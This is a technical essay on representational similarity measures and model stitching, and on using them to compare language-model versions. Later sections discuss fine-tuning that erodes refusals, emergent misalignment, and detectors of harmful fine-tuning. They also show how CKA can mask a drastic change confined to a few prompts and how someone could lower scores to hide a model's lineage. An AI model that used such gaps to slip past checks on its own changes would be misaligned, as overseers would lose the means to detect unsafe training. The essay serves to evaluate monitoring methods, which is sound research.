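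Reporting several indices is less convincing as a defence against manipulation. Some combinations add little, because one index constrains another. For example, a high Procrustes similarity guaranteed a high CKA on the dataset that Cloos and colleagues tested, so anyone who faked the first would get the second without further work.

Other indices differ only in preprocessing. A common form of representational similarity analysis, which compares tables of distances between inputs, could give values largely independent of CKA's. When Cloos and colleagues centred those tables first, the analysis became equivalent to CKA.

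Lowering several scores together seems easy. In the experiment with the vision transformer, Huang and colleagues targeted only CKA, but nearest-neighbour overlap fell by a comparable amount, both on the original 512 photographs and on new ones. Targeting neighbour overlap instead gave similar results. Their method accepts any objective with a gradient, so an attacker could add further indices, but neither they nor Davari and colleagues report optimising a network against many indices at once.

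Directions that the readout doesn't use can also raise every common index at once. Suppose two networks have ten hidden units each, and the inputs are all 2,048 combinations of eleven independent yes-or-no properties. In both networks, nine units encode the same nine properties with values of ±3, and the readout doesn't use them. The tenth unit, with values of ±1, encodes one of the two remaining properties in the first network and the other in the second, and it alone determines the output.

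| Index | Score between the two hidden layers |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.999 |
| Squared Procrustes distance | 0.02 |
| Mean CCA | 0.9 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 3 | 1 |

The networks are nearly the same according to all four indices, but their outputs are completely unrelated. Real networks are unlikely to be this extreme unless someone builds them that way. Adding more indices of this kind wouldn't solve the problem, because they are computed only from the activations and don't account for which directions the later layers use. Comparing the outputs would reveal the difference, as would feeding one network's activations into the other's later layers.

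## Model stitching and what a successful stitch shows

Model stitching connects the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver, and tests whether the combined network still works. A small trained layer between them, the stitch, converts the sender's activations into ones the receiver can use. In the last example, with two ten-unit layers and a CKA of 0.999, no stitch could make the combined network perform above chance on the receiver's task, because the sender's activations contain no information about the property that determines the receiver's output.

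### The procedure

1. Take two trained networks and freeze all their weights.
2. Choose a layer in each, usually at the same position in two networks with the same architecture.
3. Insert a new layer that takes the sender's activations and passes its output to the receiver's remaining layers.
4. Train only this new layer.
5. Compare the accuracy of the combined network on test data with the receiver's own accuracy.

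The stitched network computes T_B(S(R_A(x))), where R_A maps an input x to the sender's activations, S is the stitch, and T_B maps the receiver's activations to its output. The stitching penalty is the receiver's accuracy minus the stitched network's accuracy.

For the toy networks at the start, a stitch from A to B only has to swap the two units, and a stitch from A to C has to multiply the activations by Q. Both stitched networks then produce the original outputs.

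A powerful stitch could learn the task by itself, so researchers restrict it to a linear map plus a constant. In a transformer, the same map applies to every token. In a convolutional network, the stitch is a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position but can't move information between positions. It therefore can't undo a fixed scrambling of the positions, which would leave CKA on flattened activations unchanged.

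In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) describe stitching as a compromise between connecting two networks directly and retraining all the receiver's layers. A direct connection fails even if the networks differ only in the order of their units. Retraining is too permissive, since it can give good results even on top of an untrained network. Linear probes are also simple, but they do badly on early layers, where the classes are not yet linearly separable. A stitch avoids this problem by using the receiver's later layers as a nonlinear decoder.

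Bansal and colleagues also stitched from an untrained sender, to check that the stitching layer wasn't itself responsible for the stitched network's accuracy. The penalty was high at deep layers but low at the first few, where CKA between trained and untrained networks was also high. Success at a very early layer is therefore weak evidence that two networks learned the same thing.

A stitch can succeed in one direction and fail in the other, because the receiver's layer may lack information that the sender's later layers use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* therefore requires stitching to succeed in both directions for two representations to count as functionally similar for a task.

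### What the stitch learns to reproduce

The stitched network is usually trained to predict the correct label for each input. It can instead be trained to match the receiver's own output, so that it learns to imitate the receiver, including its mistakes. Csiszárik and colleagues tried both and found that the results were highly correlated. In both cases, the training signal passes back through the receiver's later layers, so the stitch can produce any activations that lead to the desired output.

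Direct matching makes the stitched activations as close as possible to the receiver's normal activations, without using the network's output. If X and Y are the sender's and receiver's activations on the same inputs, the stitch is the matrix M that minimises ‖XM − Y‖. The solution is M = X⁺Y, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, and finding it takes one calculation instead of many training steps. Researchers can then report either the remaining error or the accuracy of the stitched network.

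These two numbers can lead to opposite conclusions. In the ten-unit example, direct matching reproduces nine of the receiver's units exactly and sets the tenth to zero. This accounts for 98.8% of the variance, but the stitched network performs no better than chance because the tenth unit alone determines the output.

### Early results

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching layers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* and called the resulting hybrids "Franken-CNNs". The receiver was AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier with a 43% error rate on ImageNet. They replaced its first layers with those of three other networks, trained on ImageNet, photographs of places, or both. The table gives the error rate on ImageNet after stitching.

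| Stitched after convolutional layer | ImageNet sender | Places sender | Sender trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Without a trained stitch, the error was above 99%. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first layers are generic and the later ones more specific to the task.

Bansal and colleagues extended the method to test whether all successful networks learn roughly the same representations, which they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario, or whether each learns its own incompatible ones. Their results favoured the Anna Karenina scenario. Pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers with different random initialisations could be stitched at every layer with a penalty of at most about 3 percentage points. This held for several residual networks, a plain convolutional network and a vision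 transformer. On ImageNet, self-supervised networks could be stitched into a supervised one with a penalty of at most about 5 points.

They also found that layers from a better network could improve a weaker one. A receiver trained on 10,000 images became more accurate with early layers from a network trained on 25,000. Layers from wider networks, or from networks trained for longer, gave similar improvements.

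Csiszárik and colleagues obtained similar results at about the same time with three convolutional architectures. Stitches trained using the receiver's outputs nearly always preserved most of its accuracy. The worst, after the first layer of a ResNet-20, preserved 80% of it. Direct matching worked fairly well at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several others.

Stitching also works to some extent between language models of different sizes. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) trained linear stitches between models from the same family that had the same training data. The stitched models predicted the next token almost as well as the receiving model. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the two models use their activations, which no linear map can remove.

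### Where stitching and CKA disagree

Bansal and colleagues compared a self-supervised and a supervised ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. CKA between corresponding layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. CKA between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images fell to 0 at some layers, although stitching in layers trained on more images could improve a network trained on fewer.

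They attribute the disagreement to directions in the representations that don't matter for classification. Adding 1,000 neurons that output random noise to a layer lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitch can discard them. Similarly, a stitch from toy network D to F, or from F to D, would work perfectly, although their CKA is only 0.08.

Csiszárik and colleagues deliberately made CKA and stitching accuracy disagree. They stitched a network to itself with a layer that initially changed nothing, then trained that layer to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA between the original and stitched activations fell below 0.7, and accuracy hardly changed. Ordinary stitches between separate networks of the same general type had an average CKA of 0.92. In another experiment, CKA between the stitched activations and the receiver's normal ones fell during training while the stitched network's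 performance improved.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) uses kernel alignment, which is CKA without the centring, to bound the extra error caused by stitching. The result assumes that the receiver's later layers can't magnify a change in their input by more than a fixed factor. The bound limits how badly a stitch can do when alignment is high, but it doesn't rule out a good stitch when alignment is low.

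Bansal and colleagues described the successfully stitched networks as having nearly equivalent representations, but later experiments have undermined that inference.

### Late layers stitched into early ones

Early studies mostly stitched layers at matching positions in the two networks. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) instead connected every block of one network to every block of another. They trained 16 small residual networks, with 10 to 18 layers, to above 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and stitched all 256 ordered pairs. When the feature maps of two layers differed in height and width, the stitch also resized them to match.

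A sender's layer worked well in place of almost any receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, although it was expected to work well only in place of its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbours. Even a layer near the end of the sender could feed one near the start of the receiver with high accuracy, but stitching early layers into much later ones generally failed. The same pattern appeared between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. Controls with untrained networks mostly gave low accuracy, so the stitches weren't powerful enough to learn the task alone.

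One explanation is that late layers keep most of the information in early layers. Another is that a late layer already encodes the class, and the stitch only needs to pass it on in a form the receiver's remaining layers can use. Hernandez and colleagues called this second explanation the hacking hypothesis. They tested it by comparing the task-trained stitches' activations with the receiver's normal ones, using directly matched stitches as a baseline. The task-trained activations were usually further from the normal ones than the baseline was, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

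### Activations the receiver never normally gets

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, provided much stronger evidence for this hypothesis. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and repeated Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test both between networks and within a single network, where every layer should be most similar to itself.

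| Method | Same network: ResNet-18 | Same network: transformer | Two networks: ResNet-18 | Two networks: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Stitch trained on labels | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, by remaining error | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

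When stitches in the transformers were trained on labels, a layer scored higher with some other layer than with itself about three times out of four. Many of these failures were probably near-ties, because stitches between distant layers often reached almost the same accuracy. But a measure that gives nearly the same score to most pairs of layers is little help in identifying which layers are alike.

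Each stitch started from the direct-matching solution, which leaves activations unchanged when a layer is stitched to itself. Training on labels must therefore have moved the stitch away from that solution. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it moved towards activations that the receiving network never produces on real images.

To check whether stitched activations resembled normal ones, the researchers trained a separate detector for each layer to distinguish its normal activations on CIFAR-10 images from its activations on unrelated images. They then gave the detector the stitched activations. The score is the probability that the detector rates a random stitched activation as more unusual than a random normal one, so 0.5 means it can't tell them apart and 1 means complete separation. For label-trained stitches, the score was often close to 1, even when the stitched network was highly accurate.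 In the transformers, and towards the end of the ResNets, this happened even between matching layers. Some stitches that connected a layer to itself also produced clearly abnormal activations.

A stitch trained on labels can therefore reach high accuracy while producing activations quite unlike the receiver's own. By contrast, whenever a stitch fitted by direct matching reached high accuracy, the detector classified its activations as normal.

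### Stitching colours and noise into image classifiers

Even if matching layers can be stitched, the networks may rely on different features of the input. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this with networks whose features they could control. They gave each handwritten digit class its own background colour, so either shape or colour was enough to identify the class. One ResNet-18 had learned to use only shape, because the colours in its training images were random, while other networks had learned to use only colour.

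Smith and colleagues stitched colour networks, which ignored shape, into a shape network, which ignored colour. On images where colour and digit matched, the stitches worked at all five positions they tried, and the stitched networks were more accurate than the shape network alone. By the usual criterion, the colour networks were fully compatible with the shape network, even though they relied on different features.

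In this experiment, a network that classifies by colour may still pass on some information about shape. To rule that out, Smith and colleagues used plain coloured images with no digits. They trained the sender only on such images and the receiver only on greyscale digits. They then trained and tested the stitch on the coloured images, with one colour for each class. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every position, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on greyscale digits.

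They then replaced the sender with noise, drawing one random vector for each of the ten classes and making 6,000 noisy copies of it. The shape classifier still matched its normal accuracy when stitched to these vectors, even though no network had processed any image to produce them.

The next table shows results for larger ResNet-50 networks. Stylized ImageNet is a version of ImageNet in which texture no longer indicates the class, so networks trained on it must rely on shape. The baseline is the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except in the first row, where it is the Stylized network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images.

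| Sender → receiver | Before block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Before classifier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized ImageNet | 58.4% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized ImageNet → ImageNet | 10.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, ten classes → birdsong | 15.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
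| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.8% | 4.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |

The birdsong result is less surprising than it sounds. The receiver had learned to recognise ten species from spectrograms of their songs, and the stitch fed it activations from photographs. (The paper's abstract suggests the opposite direction, with the ImageNet network as the receiver.) The stitched network beat the baseline only at the last position, just before the classifier. A stitch there multiplies the activations by a matrix M, and the classifier multiplies the result by its weights W. With ten classes and hundreds of units, training M can normally make the product MW equal any linear classifier. The stitched network is then a linear probe on the sender, so its success is not evidence about the receiver.

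The noise result is harder to dismiss because it already appears when the stitch is placed before the third block, where several nonlinear layers of the receiver still have to process the stitched activations.

Smith and colleagues also questioned whether a stitch that raises accuracy identifies the better representation. The colour network improved the shape network, but at some layers the shape network also improved the colour network, and they can't both be the better one. Even stitching the shape network to itself raised its accuracy. The stitch is an extra trained layer, so it may account for part of any improvement.

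### Why a stitch only needs clusters

The stitch most likely produces these results by mapping clusters of activations to other clusters. By its later layers, a good classifier has usually gathered the inputs of each class into a cluster. For k classes, let A be the matrix whose k rows are the sender's average activations for each class, and let B be the matrix whose corresponding rows are activations that make the receiver output each class.

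The rows of A are the centres of the sender's clusters, and the rows of B are points that the receiver classifies as desired. If the rows of A are linearly independent, the matrix M = A⁺B satisfies AM = B, so it maps each centre to the corresponding point. An input whose representation differs from its cluster's centre by e lands eM away from that point. The receiver still classifies the input as desired if the clusters are tight enough for eM to be small.

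The calculation doesn't depend on which input features created the clusters. It works for colours, shapes and even random vectors, since ten random vectors with hundreds of entries are almost certain to be linearly independent. The ten-unit example works the same way. If we train the stitch on the sender's labels instead of the receiver's, it can copy the sender's tenth unit into the receiver's tenth unit. The stitched network is then 100% accurate, even though the two units encode unrelated properties.

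Two further experiments by Smith and colleagues support this explanation. Accuracy fell when they spread the noise more widely around each centre. They also stitched a network to itself while shifting every label by one, so that an image of a 7 had to produce the answer 8. This stitch also worked, especially in the later layers. It connected each class to the receiver's response for a different class, which amounts to reordering the rows of B.

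The experiment with plain colours probably also involved abnormal activations. A plain image produces almost the same activations at every position away from the border, and a 1×1 convolution can't create differences between positions. At early layers, the receiver must therefore have received nearly uniform patterns rather than digit shapes, but it could still turn ten such patterns into ten different answers.

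One can object that the experiments with plain colours, noise and shifted labels replaced the receiver's task with another, whereas Bansal and colleagues trained and tested the stitch on the receiver's task. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and say they did it to prevent useful information from leaking through the sender. The objection doesn't apply to their first experiment, in which both networks could solve the shared task but relied on different features. Real datasets often contain several features that predict the label, and a stitch trained on labels can use whichever the sender provides.

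When a stitch trained on class labels succeeds, the sender's layer separates the classes in a form that a linear map and the receiver's later layers can use. This is useful to know for reusing parts of a network, but it doesn't show that the two networks detect the same features or would fail on the same unusual inputs.

### Direct matching as a remedy

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, with the stitched network's accuracy as the score. Direct matching trains the stitch to reproduce the receiver's normal activations, so the training doesn't favor unusual activations that happen to give the right answer. The accuracy then shows whether the reproduced activations preserve the information that the later layers use.

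They tested it with the correlation method of Ding and colleagues, using linear probes to measure what each representation can do. On ResNet-18 and the small transformer, with three image datasets, the rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.92 when they removed components from a layer, and 0.89 to 0.98 when they varied the layer and the random seed. CKA did about as well on the second test (0.86 to 0.99) but was less consistent on the first (0.63 to 0.90).

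Direct matching also takes little computation, since Balogh and Jelasity needed only 100 images to compute a stitch. Their full evaluation covered about 40,000 stitches and used more than 1.5 years of GPU time, but much of that was presumably for the detectors and label-trained stitches, which an ordinary comparison wouldn't need.

Direct matching favors strong directions, whether or not the receiver uses them. Csiszárik and colleagues showed this by limiting the stitch to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Under those limits, stitches trained through the receiver's later layers performed much better than those fitted by direct matching. A low score from direct matching may therefore mean only that the least-squares fit missed a weak but important direction.

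Fitting the stitching layer by least squares doesn't fully solve the problem of networks using different features. If colour and digit always match in the training images, the activations of a network that relies on colour can predict the average activation for each digit in a network that relies on shape, and the fit will use that correlation.

### Invariance-aware stitching

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, address this by also testing what each network ignores. If two networks use the same features, then images that look the same to the sender's early layers should also produce similar responses in the receiver. Their method works as follows:

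1. For each training image x, start from random noise and adjust it for 200 steps until the sender's activations at the chosen layer are almost the same as for x. Call the result x′.
2. Give x′ to both networks, and train the stitch to reproduce the receiver's response to x′ from the sender's activations.
3. Test the stitched network on ordinary images, and measure how closely its class probabilities agree with the receiver's.

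If the sender recognises only colour, x′ must have the right colour but needn't contain a digit. A receiver that recognises shapes will then respond to x′ more or less arbitrarily, and the stitch learns to reproduce that response. As a result, the stitched network disagrees with the receiver on real images. If both networks use shape, x′ should preserve enough of it for the receiver to respond as it would to x.

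The stitching layer must be trained on targets from the receiver, not on the correct labels. Athanasiadis and colleagues tried training it to match the receiver's outputs, the receiver's activations at the stitch (direct matching), and, as a new target, the receiver's activations both at the stitch and at later layers up to the last hidden one.

They stitched four senders into the same CIFAR-10 classifier: the classifier itself, a copy with a different random start, a self-supervised network, and a network that relied on coloured pixels added to the images as a clue to the class. Ordinary stitching gave high agreement in the deep layers for all four, whichever target it used. With the new procedure, agreement fell more sharply the more the sender differed from the receiver, and it quickly dropped to chance for the network that relied on coloured pixels.

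In a second test, the coloured pixels appeared only in the images used to train the stitch, not in those used to train either network. Ordinary stitches, including those trained by direct matching, learned to use this clue. The new procedure greatly reduced the effect, often almost to zero.

The new procedure also changed an earlier conclusion about adversarially trained networks. Ordinary stitching had suggested that these robust networks were functionally similar to standard ones on ordinary images. The new procedure showed clear differences between them, and found the highest agreement between pairs of robust networks.

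Obtaining this extra information takes a lot of computation. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 need 10 million optimisation steps, counting each image separately, and the work has to be repeated for every sender and every layer. Athanasiadis and colleagues also turned off the usual random changes to the training images here, because computing a new x′ for each altered image would have been impractical.

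Stitching can also fail for technical reasons. In one study, a large vision transformer was stitched to itself with the receiver's outputs as the training target. Training didn't find the trivial solution of leaving the activations unchanged, so the check counted as failed. No training target was best for every architecture, and all the study's experiments used image classifiers.

A low score can also be hard to interpret, because the images x′ begin as noise and may look nothing like photographs. Two networks could use the same features on every real image but respond differently to these artificial ones. I think a low score is good evidence that two networks have different invariances, but less clear evidence that they rely on different features in normal use.

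### What a failed stitch shows

A stitch may fail because no suitable map exists or because training didn't find one. Csiszárik and colleagues therefore treat the accuracy of a stitched network as a lower bound on what the best stitch could achieve. They trained stitches between the same two networks from 50 random starting points and 50 direct-matching solutions. Some of the stitches with random starts got stuck at poor solutions, while those that started from direct matching consistently did well.

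The noise experiment on ImageNet may include such a failure. Accuracy was below 5% at the first two positions but 97% at the third. Smith and colleagues trained each stitch for only 20 epochs (passes through the training data) without tuning, and suggest that longer training might have made the stitches at the first two positions work.

The sender can also limit a stitched network's accuracy. Stitching the Stylized network into the ImageNet network gave at most 49% accuracy, compared with a baseline of 76%. But the test used Stylized images, on which the Stylized network itself reached only 56%, so most of the shortfall comes from the difficulty of those images rather than a mismatch between the networks.

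Balogh and Jelasity argue that label-trained stitching can still show that two layers are not functionally similar, because it accepts almost any activations that lead to the right answer. If it fails after several attempts, including one that starts from direct matching, incompatibility is a plausible explanation. A failure of direct matching alone is weaker evidence because that method is less permissive.

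A linear probe on the sender's layer helps explain why a stitch fails. If the probe does well but the stitch does badly, the class information is linearly decodable from the sender's layer, so either the receiver's later layers can't use it or training missed the right map. Stitching the receiver to itself with the same training settings helps separate these two cases, because a perfect map is known to exist there. If the probe also does badly, the classes may not yet be linearly separable at that depth. This is normal for early layers, which can still be stitched successfully into a receiver's early layers.

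## Measuring how far a language model has changed between versions

Most language models exist in several versions. A developer trains a base model, turns it into a chat version that follows instructions, and may train it further on code or mathematics. Anyone with access to the weights can then fine-tune it. A similarity index can compare any two of these versions layer by layer. Stitching layers trained on labels are less informative for this comparison, because they can succeed between networks that rely on different features.

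Researchers compare versions mainly to find out whether one released model derives from another, or whether further training has changed how a model behaves, for example by making it less safe. These two purposes require indices with nearly opposite properties.

### Testing whether one model derives from another

In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used CKA to test whether one language model was derived from another. They compared Llama-2-7B with several other models on 200 samples from the TruthfulQA question set. CKA with Llama-2-7B averaged 0.96 for models derived from it, including its chat, code and compressed versions, and 0.24 for unrelated models of similar size, such as Mistral-7B. Part of that 0.24 was probably chance similarity, because the scores of unrelated models fell below 0.2 as the number of samples grew.

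CKA can identify a model's family more reliably than it can tell close relatives apart. In *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) reproduced the method on 34 models. For each of 22 models with a documented parent, they ranked up to 19 candidate parents by CKA. The true parent came first in 15 cases and among the top three in 21. A randomly chosen pair of a model and its parent scored higher than a randomly chosen pair from different families 97% of the time, so most of the mistakes were probably between close relatives.

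The scores also depended on the models. Qwen2.5-7B and its Instruct version had a CKA of 0.816 at layer 18, whereas the models derived from Llama-2-7B averaged 0.997 at that layer in the original study. Zeng and colleagues divided each unit's activations by their standard deviation before computing CKA. They describe this as the REEF convention, although the formula in *REEF* does not include this step. Standardising gives units with low variance as much weight as units with high variance, and it means that rotating the original activations can change the CKA score.

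Comparing outputs worked better in this test. Zeng and colleagues made small edits to multiple-choice questions and recorded how each model's probabilities for the four answers changed. They then ranked candidate parents by how similar these changes were. The true parent came first in all 22 cases, but in only 18 to 20 when they reordered the answer options.

Someone may lower a model's similarity score to hide its origin, so a low score doesn't rule out shared descent.

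### Why a good lineage test is a poor test of behaviour

A lineage test should give nearly the same score whatever a developer does to a model after copying it, such as training it to refuse requests, write code or solve equations. A test for behavioural change has to respond to these changes.

The fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B in *REEF* show how little the score responds.

| Model | Further training, in tokens | CKA with Llama-2-7B, layer 18 |
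|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 0.9950 |
| Vicuna-1.5 | 370 million | 0.9985 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.9979 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.9974 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.9947 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.9962 |

Llemma, a mathematics model, was trained further on 140,000 times as much data as the finance model, but its CKA score was slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues also removed up to 90% of Llama-2-7B's parameters without retraining it. CKA still identified the damaged models as its descendants, although they predicted text much worse. This is useful for testing lineage, but it means a model can score 0.99 on CKA despite a severe loss of ability.

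### Similarity scores beside measured safety behaviour

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured both CKA and safety. They fine-tuned the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 10,000 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and general reasoning. None of the examples was harmful, but the share of 300 harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7B model.

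Zhu and colleagues then computed linear CKA between each model's original and fine-tuned versions, separately for the 300 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones. They used the activations at the last token of each prompt. To find layers where the change was specific to harmful requests, they divided 1 − CKA on the harmful requests by 1 − CKA on the harmless ones. The table shows selected layers, numbered from 0.

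| Model and layer | CKA, harmful requests | CKA, harmless requests | Ratio of 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, layer 10 | 0.976 | 0.984 | 1.50 |
| 3B, layer 23 | 0.819 | 0.920 | 2.27 |
| 3B, layer 35 (last) | 0.459 | 0.472 | 1.02 |
| 7B, layer 10 | 0.913 | 0.934 | 1.31 |
| 7B, layer 17 | 0.780 | 0.853 | 1.50 |
| 7B, layer 24 | 0.737 | 0.623 | 0.70 |
| 7B, layer 27 (last) | 0.674 | 0.576 | 0.77 |

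The size of the drop in CKA is a poor measure of how much safety a model has lost. In the last layer, CKA on harmful requests dropped much more for the 3B model than for the 7B model, but the 7B model's rate of harmful answers rose slightly more. In the deeper layers of the 7B model, the representations of harmless requests changed more than those of harmful ones.

CKA also doesn't measure the amount of training. At layer 18 of the 7B model, training on 10,000 examples lowered CKA to 0.76 on harmful requests and 0.84 on harmless ones, while Llemma scored 0.996 at layer 18 after training on 700 billion tokens. The two studies used different base models, prompts and token positions, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

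The ratio is also hard to interpret because it compares CKA on two different sets of prompts. If fine-tuning adds independent noise of variance v to activations with variance a in every direction, then CKA = a/(a + v). Suppose v is 0.1, and a is 1 for the harmful requests and 2 for the more varied harmless ones. Then 1 − CKA is 0.091 for the harmful requests and 0.048 for the harmless ones, a ratio of 1.9, although fine-tuning added the same amount of noise to both sets. The published CKA tables cover only the two models that became less safe, so they don't show what ratio to expect when safety stays the same.

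Zhu and colleagues therefore needed other evidence that these layers mattered. A probe distinguished harmful from harmless requests with 98% accuracy before and after fine-tuning, so the information needed to tell them apart remained. Another probe, trained to predict whether the model would refuse, beat the majority-class baseline in some layers before fine-tuning but in none afterwards.

They also repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on changes along a "safety direction", the average difference between the activations for a refusal and for a compliant answer. In the 7B model, applying the penalty to layers 15–19, where the ratio was highest, lowered the rate of harmful answers to 11.3%. Extending it to layer 23, which added three layers with a ratio below 1, raised the rate to 19.3%. In the 3B model, penalising only the layers with the highest ratios left the rate at 18.7%, and it returned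 to 10.0% only when the penalty covered layers 19–32. The CKA ratio thus helped them choose where to intervene, but they needed the interventions to find out which layers mattered.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on using the amount of representational change as a warning sign. It studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, begins to behave badly in unrelated situations. Over repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment, representational drift rose and fell throughout training, whether the models were becoming more or less aligned. Changes in the direction of the weight updates did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour either.

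Measures that track a relevant direction have done better. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured the probability that a model's answer would open with a refusal. Harmful fine-tuning lowered this probability from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models, and a direction associated with harmfulness turned by an average of 54°. With a defence applied during training, the direction turned by only 20° and the models refused more often. This is consistent with the direction mattering for refusal, but a defence that limited every kind of change could have produced the same pattern.

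### How a complete change on a few prompts disappears

An index computed over a mixed set of prompts can hide a large change that affects only some of them. Suppose fine-tuning leaves most activations exactly as they were, but gives a fraction q of the prompts entirely new ones. The new activations are unrelated to the old ones but have the same mean and covariance, Σ. With many prompts:

1. The unchanged prompts contribute (1 − q)Σ to the covariance between the old and new versions. The changed prompts contribute nothing on average, so XᵀY/n ≈ (1 − q)Σ.
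2. Each version's own covariance is still Σ, so XᵀX/n ≈ YᵀY/n ≈ Σ.
3. Substituting these into the formula for CKA gives (1 − q)²‖Σ‖² / ‖Σ‖² = (1 − q)².

CKA compares pairs of prompts. If a share q of the prompts changed, then (1 − q)² is the share of pairs in which neither prompt changed. The Procrustes overlap s is 1 − q, so the squared Procrustes distance, 2(1 − s), is 2q.

| Share of prompts with entirely new activations | CKA | Squared Procrustes distance |
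|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 |

If 1% of the test prompts are harmful requests, a model can represent every one of them in a completely new way and still have a CKA of 0.98 with its earlier version. Adding independent noise with 2% of the variance to every prompt's representation also gives 0.98, so the score doesn't distinguish a drastic change on a few prompts from a slight change on all of them. CKA computed on the harmful requests alone would be about 0 in the first case and 0.98 in the second.

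Fine-tuning rarely replaces activations completely, so changing a model's behaviour on 1% of prompts would usually lower CKA by less than 0.02. If no prompt in the test set triggers the new behaviour, the score may not change at all.

### The right null hypothesis

Two versions of one model almost always pass the usual permutation test, whether fine-tuning changed nothing important or removed every refusal. The relevant null hypothesis is that the model has not changed, whereas the permutation test's null hypothesis is that the versions are unrelated. A distance suits this question better than a calibrated similarity score because it is zero when nothing has changed. The centered kernel distance that Xiong and colleagues analyse is zero when both versions have the same centred similarity structure. However, they warn that bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data,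 is unreliable when this distance is at or near zero.

A null hypothesis of "no change" is too strict, because almost any further training alters the activations slightly, and a precise enough measurement would detect the difference. A more useful null hypothesis is that the model has changed no more than it would under comparable training that does not affect the behaviour of interest. Testing this requires reference models, made by fine-tuning the same original model on harmless data with similar settings.

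*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning to detect harmful training data. It subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompts, filters out changes that seem to reflect style, and measures the size of what remains. It flags a model whose score is more than two standard deviations above the average for clean fine-tunes. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the scores perfectly separated clean fine-tunes from those in which 1% of the training examples gave harmful medical advice. Harmful answers became detectable in the model's outputs only when 7.5% of the examples were harmful.

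A later test was much less favourable. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, adapted the method to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A harmfully trained model scored higher than a harmless one 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the test, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't contradict the original result, because the models, training data and fine-tuning methods differed, but a threshold that works on one small model may not carry over to others.

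Bao and colleagues' own method compares weights instead of activations, and shows why the size of a change is often less informative than its direction. They fine-tuned reference models to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them, or to do ordinary tasks. They then approximated an unknown model's weight change as

γ₁ × (average change from harmful training) + γ₂ × (average change from harmless training),

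with neither coefficient allowed to be negative. The score is γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂), so it depends on the direction of the change and not on its overall size.

The most informative test used pairs of models trained on the same prompts in the same order, with different answers only to harmful requests. One model in each pair learned to comply with those requests and the other to refuse them. The direction-based score ranked the compliant model higher 99% of the time, compared with 74% for the size of the weight change. CKA shares the size measure's limitation because it also reduces a change to a single amount and discards its direction.

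### Comparing versions unit by unit

Fine-tuning usually leaves a model's units recognisable, so researchers can also compare its versions directly. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on Llama-2-7B's activations to distinguish true from false answers, then applied them to other models without retraining. Accuracy was about 80% on models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B and about 50%, no better than guessing, on unrelated ones. The classifiers could not have transferred if fine-tuning had scrambled the units.

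The simplest direct comparison is to subtract the old activations from the new ones, prompt by prompt. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the activations for prompt i before and after training, ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖/‖xᵢ‖ is the relative size of the change. Sorting the prompts by this ratio would reveal the changed 1% in the dilution example, but averaging it would not, so the largest values and the whole distribution are worth examining.

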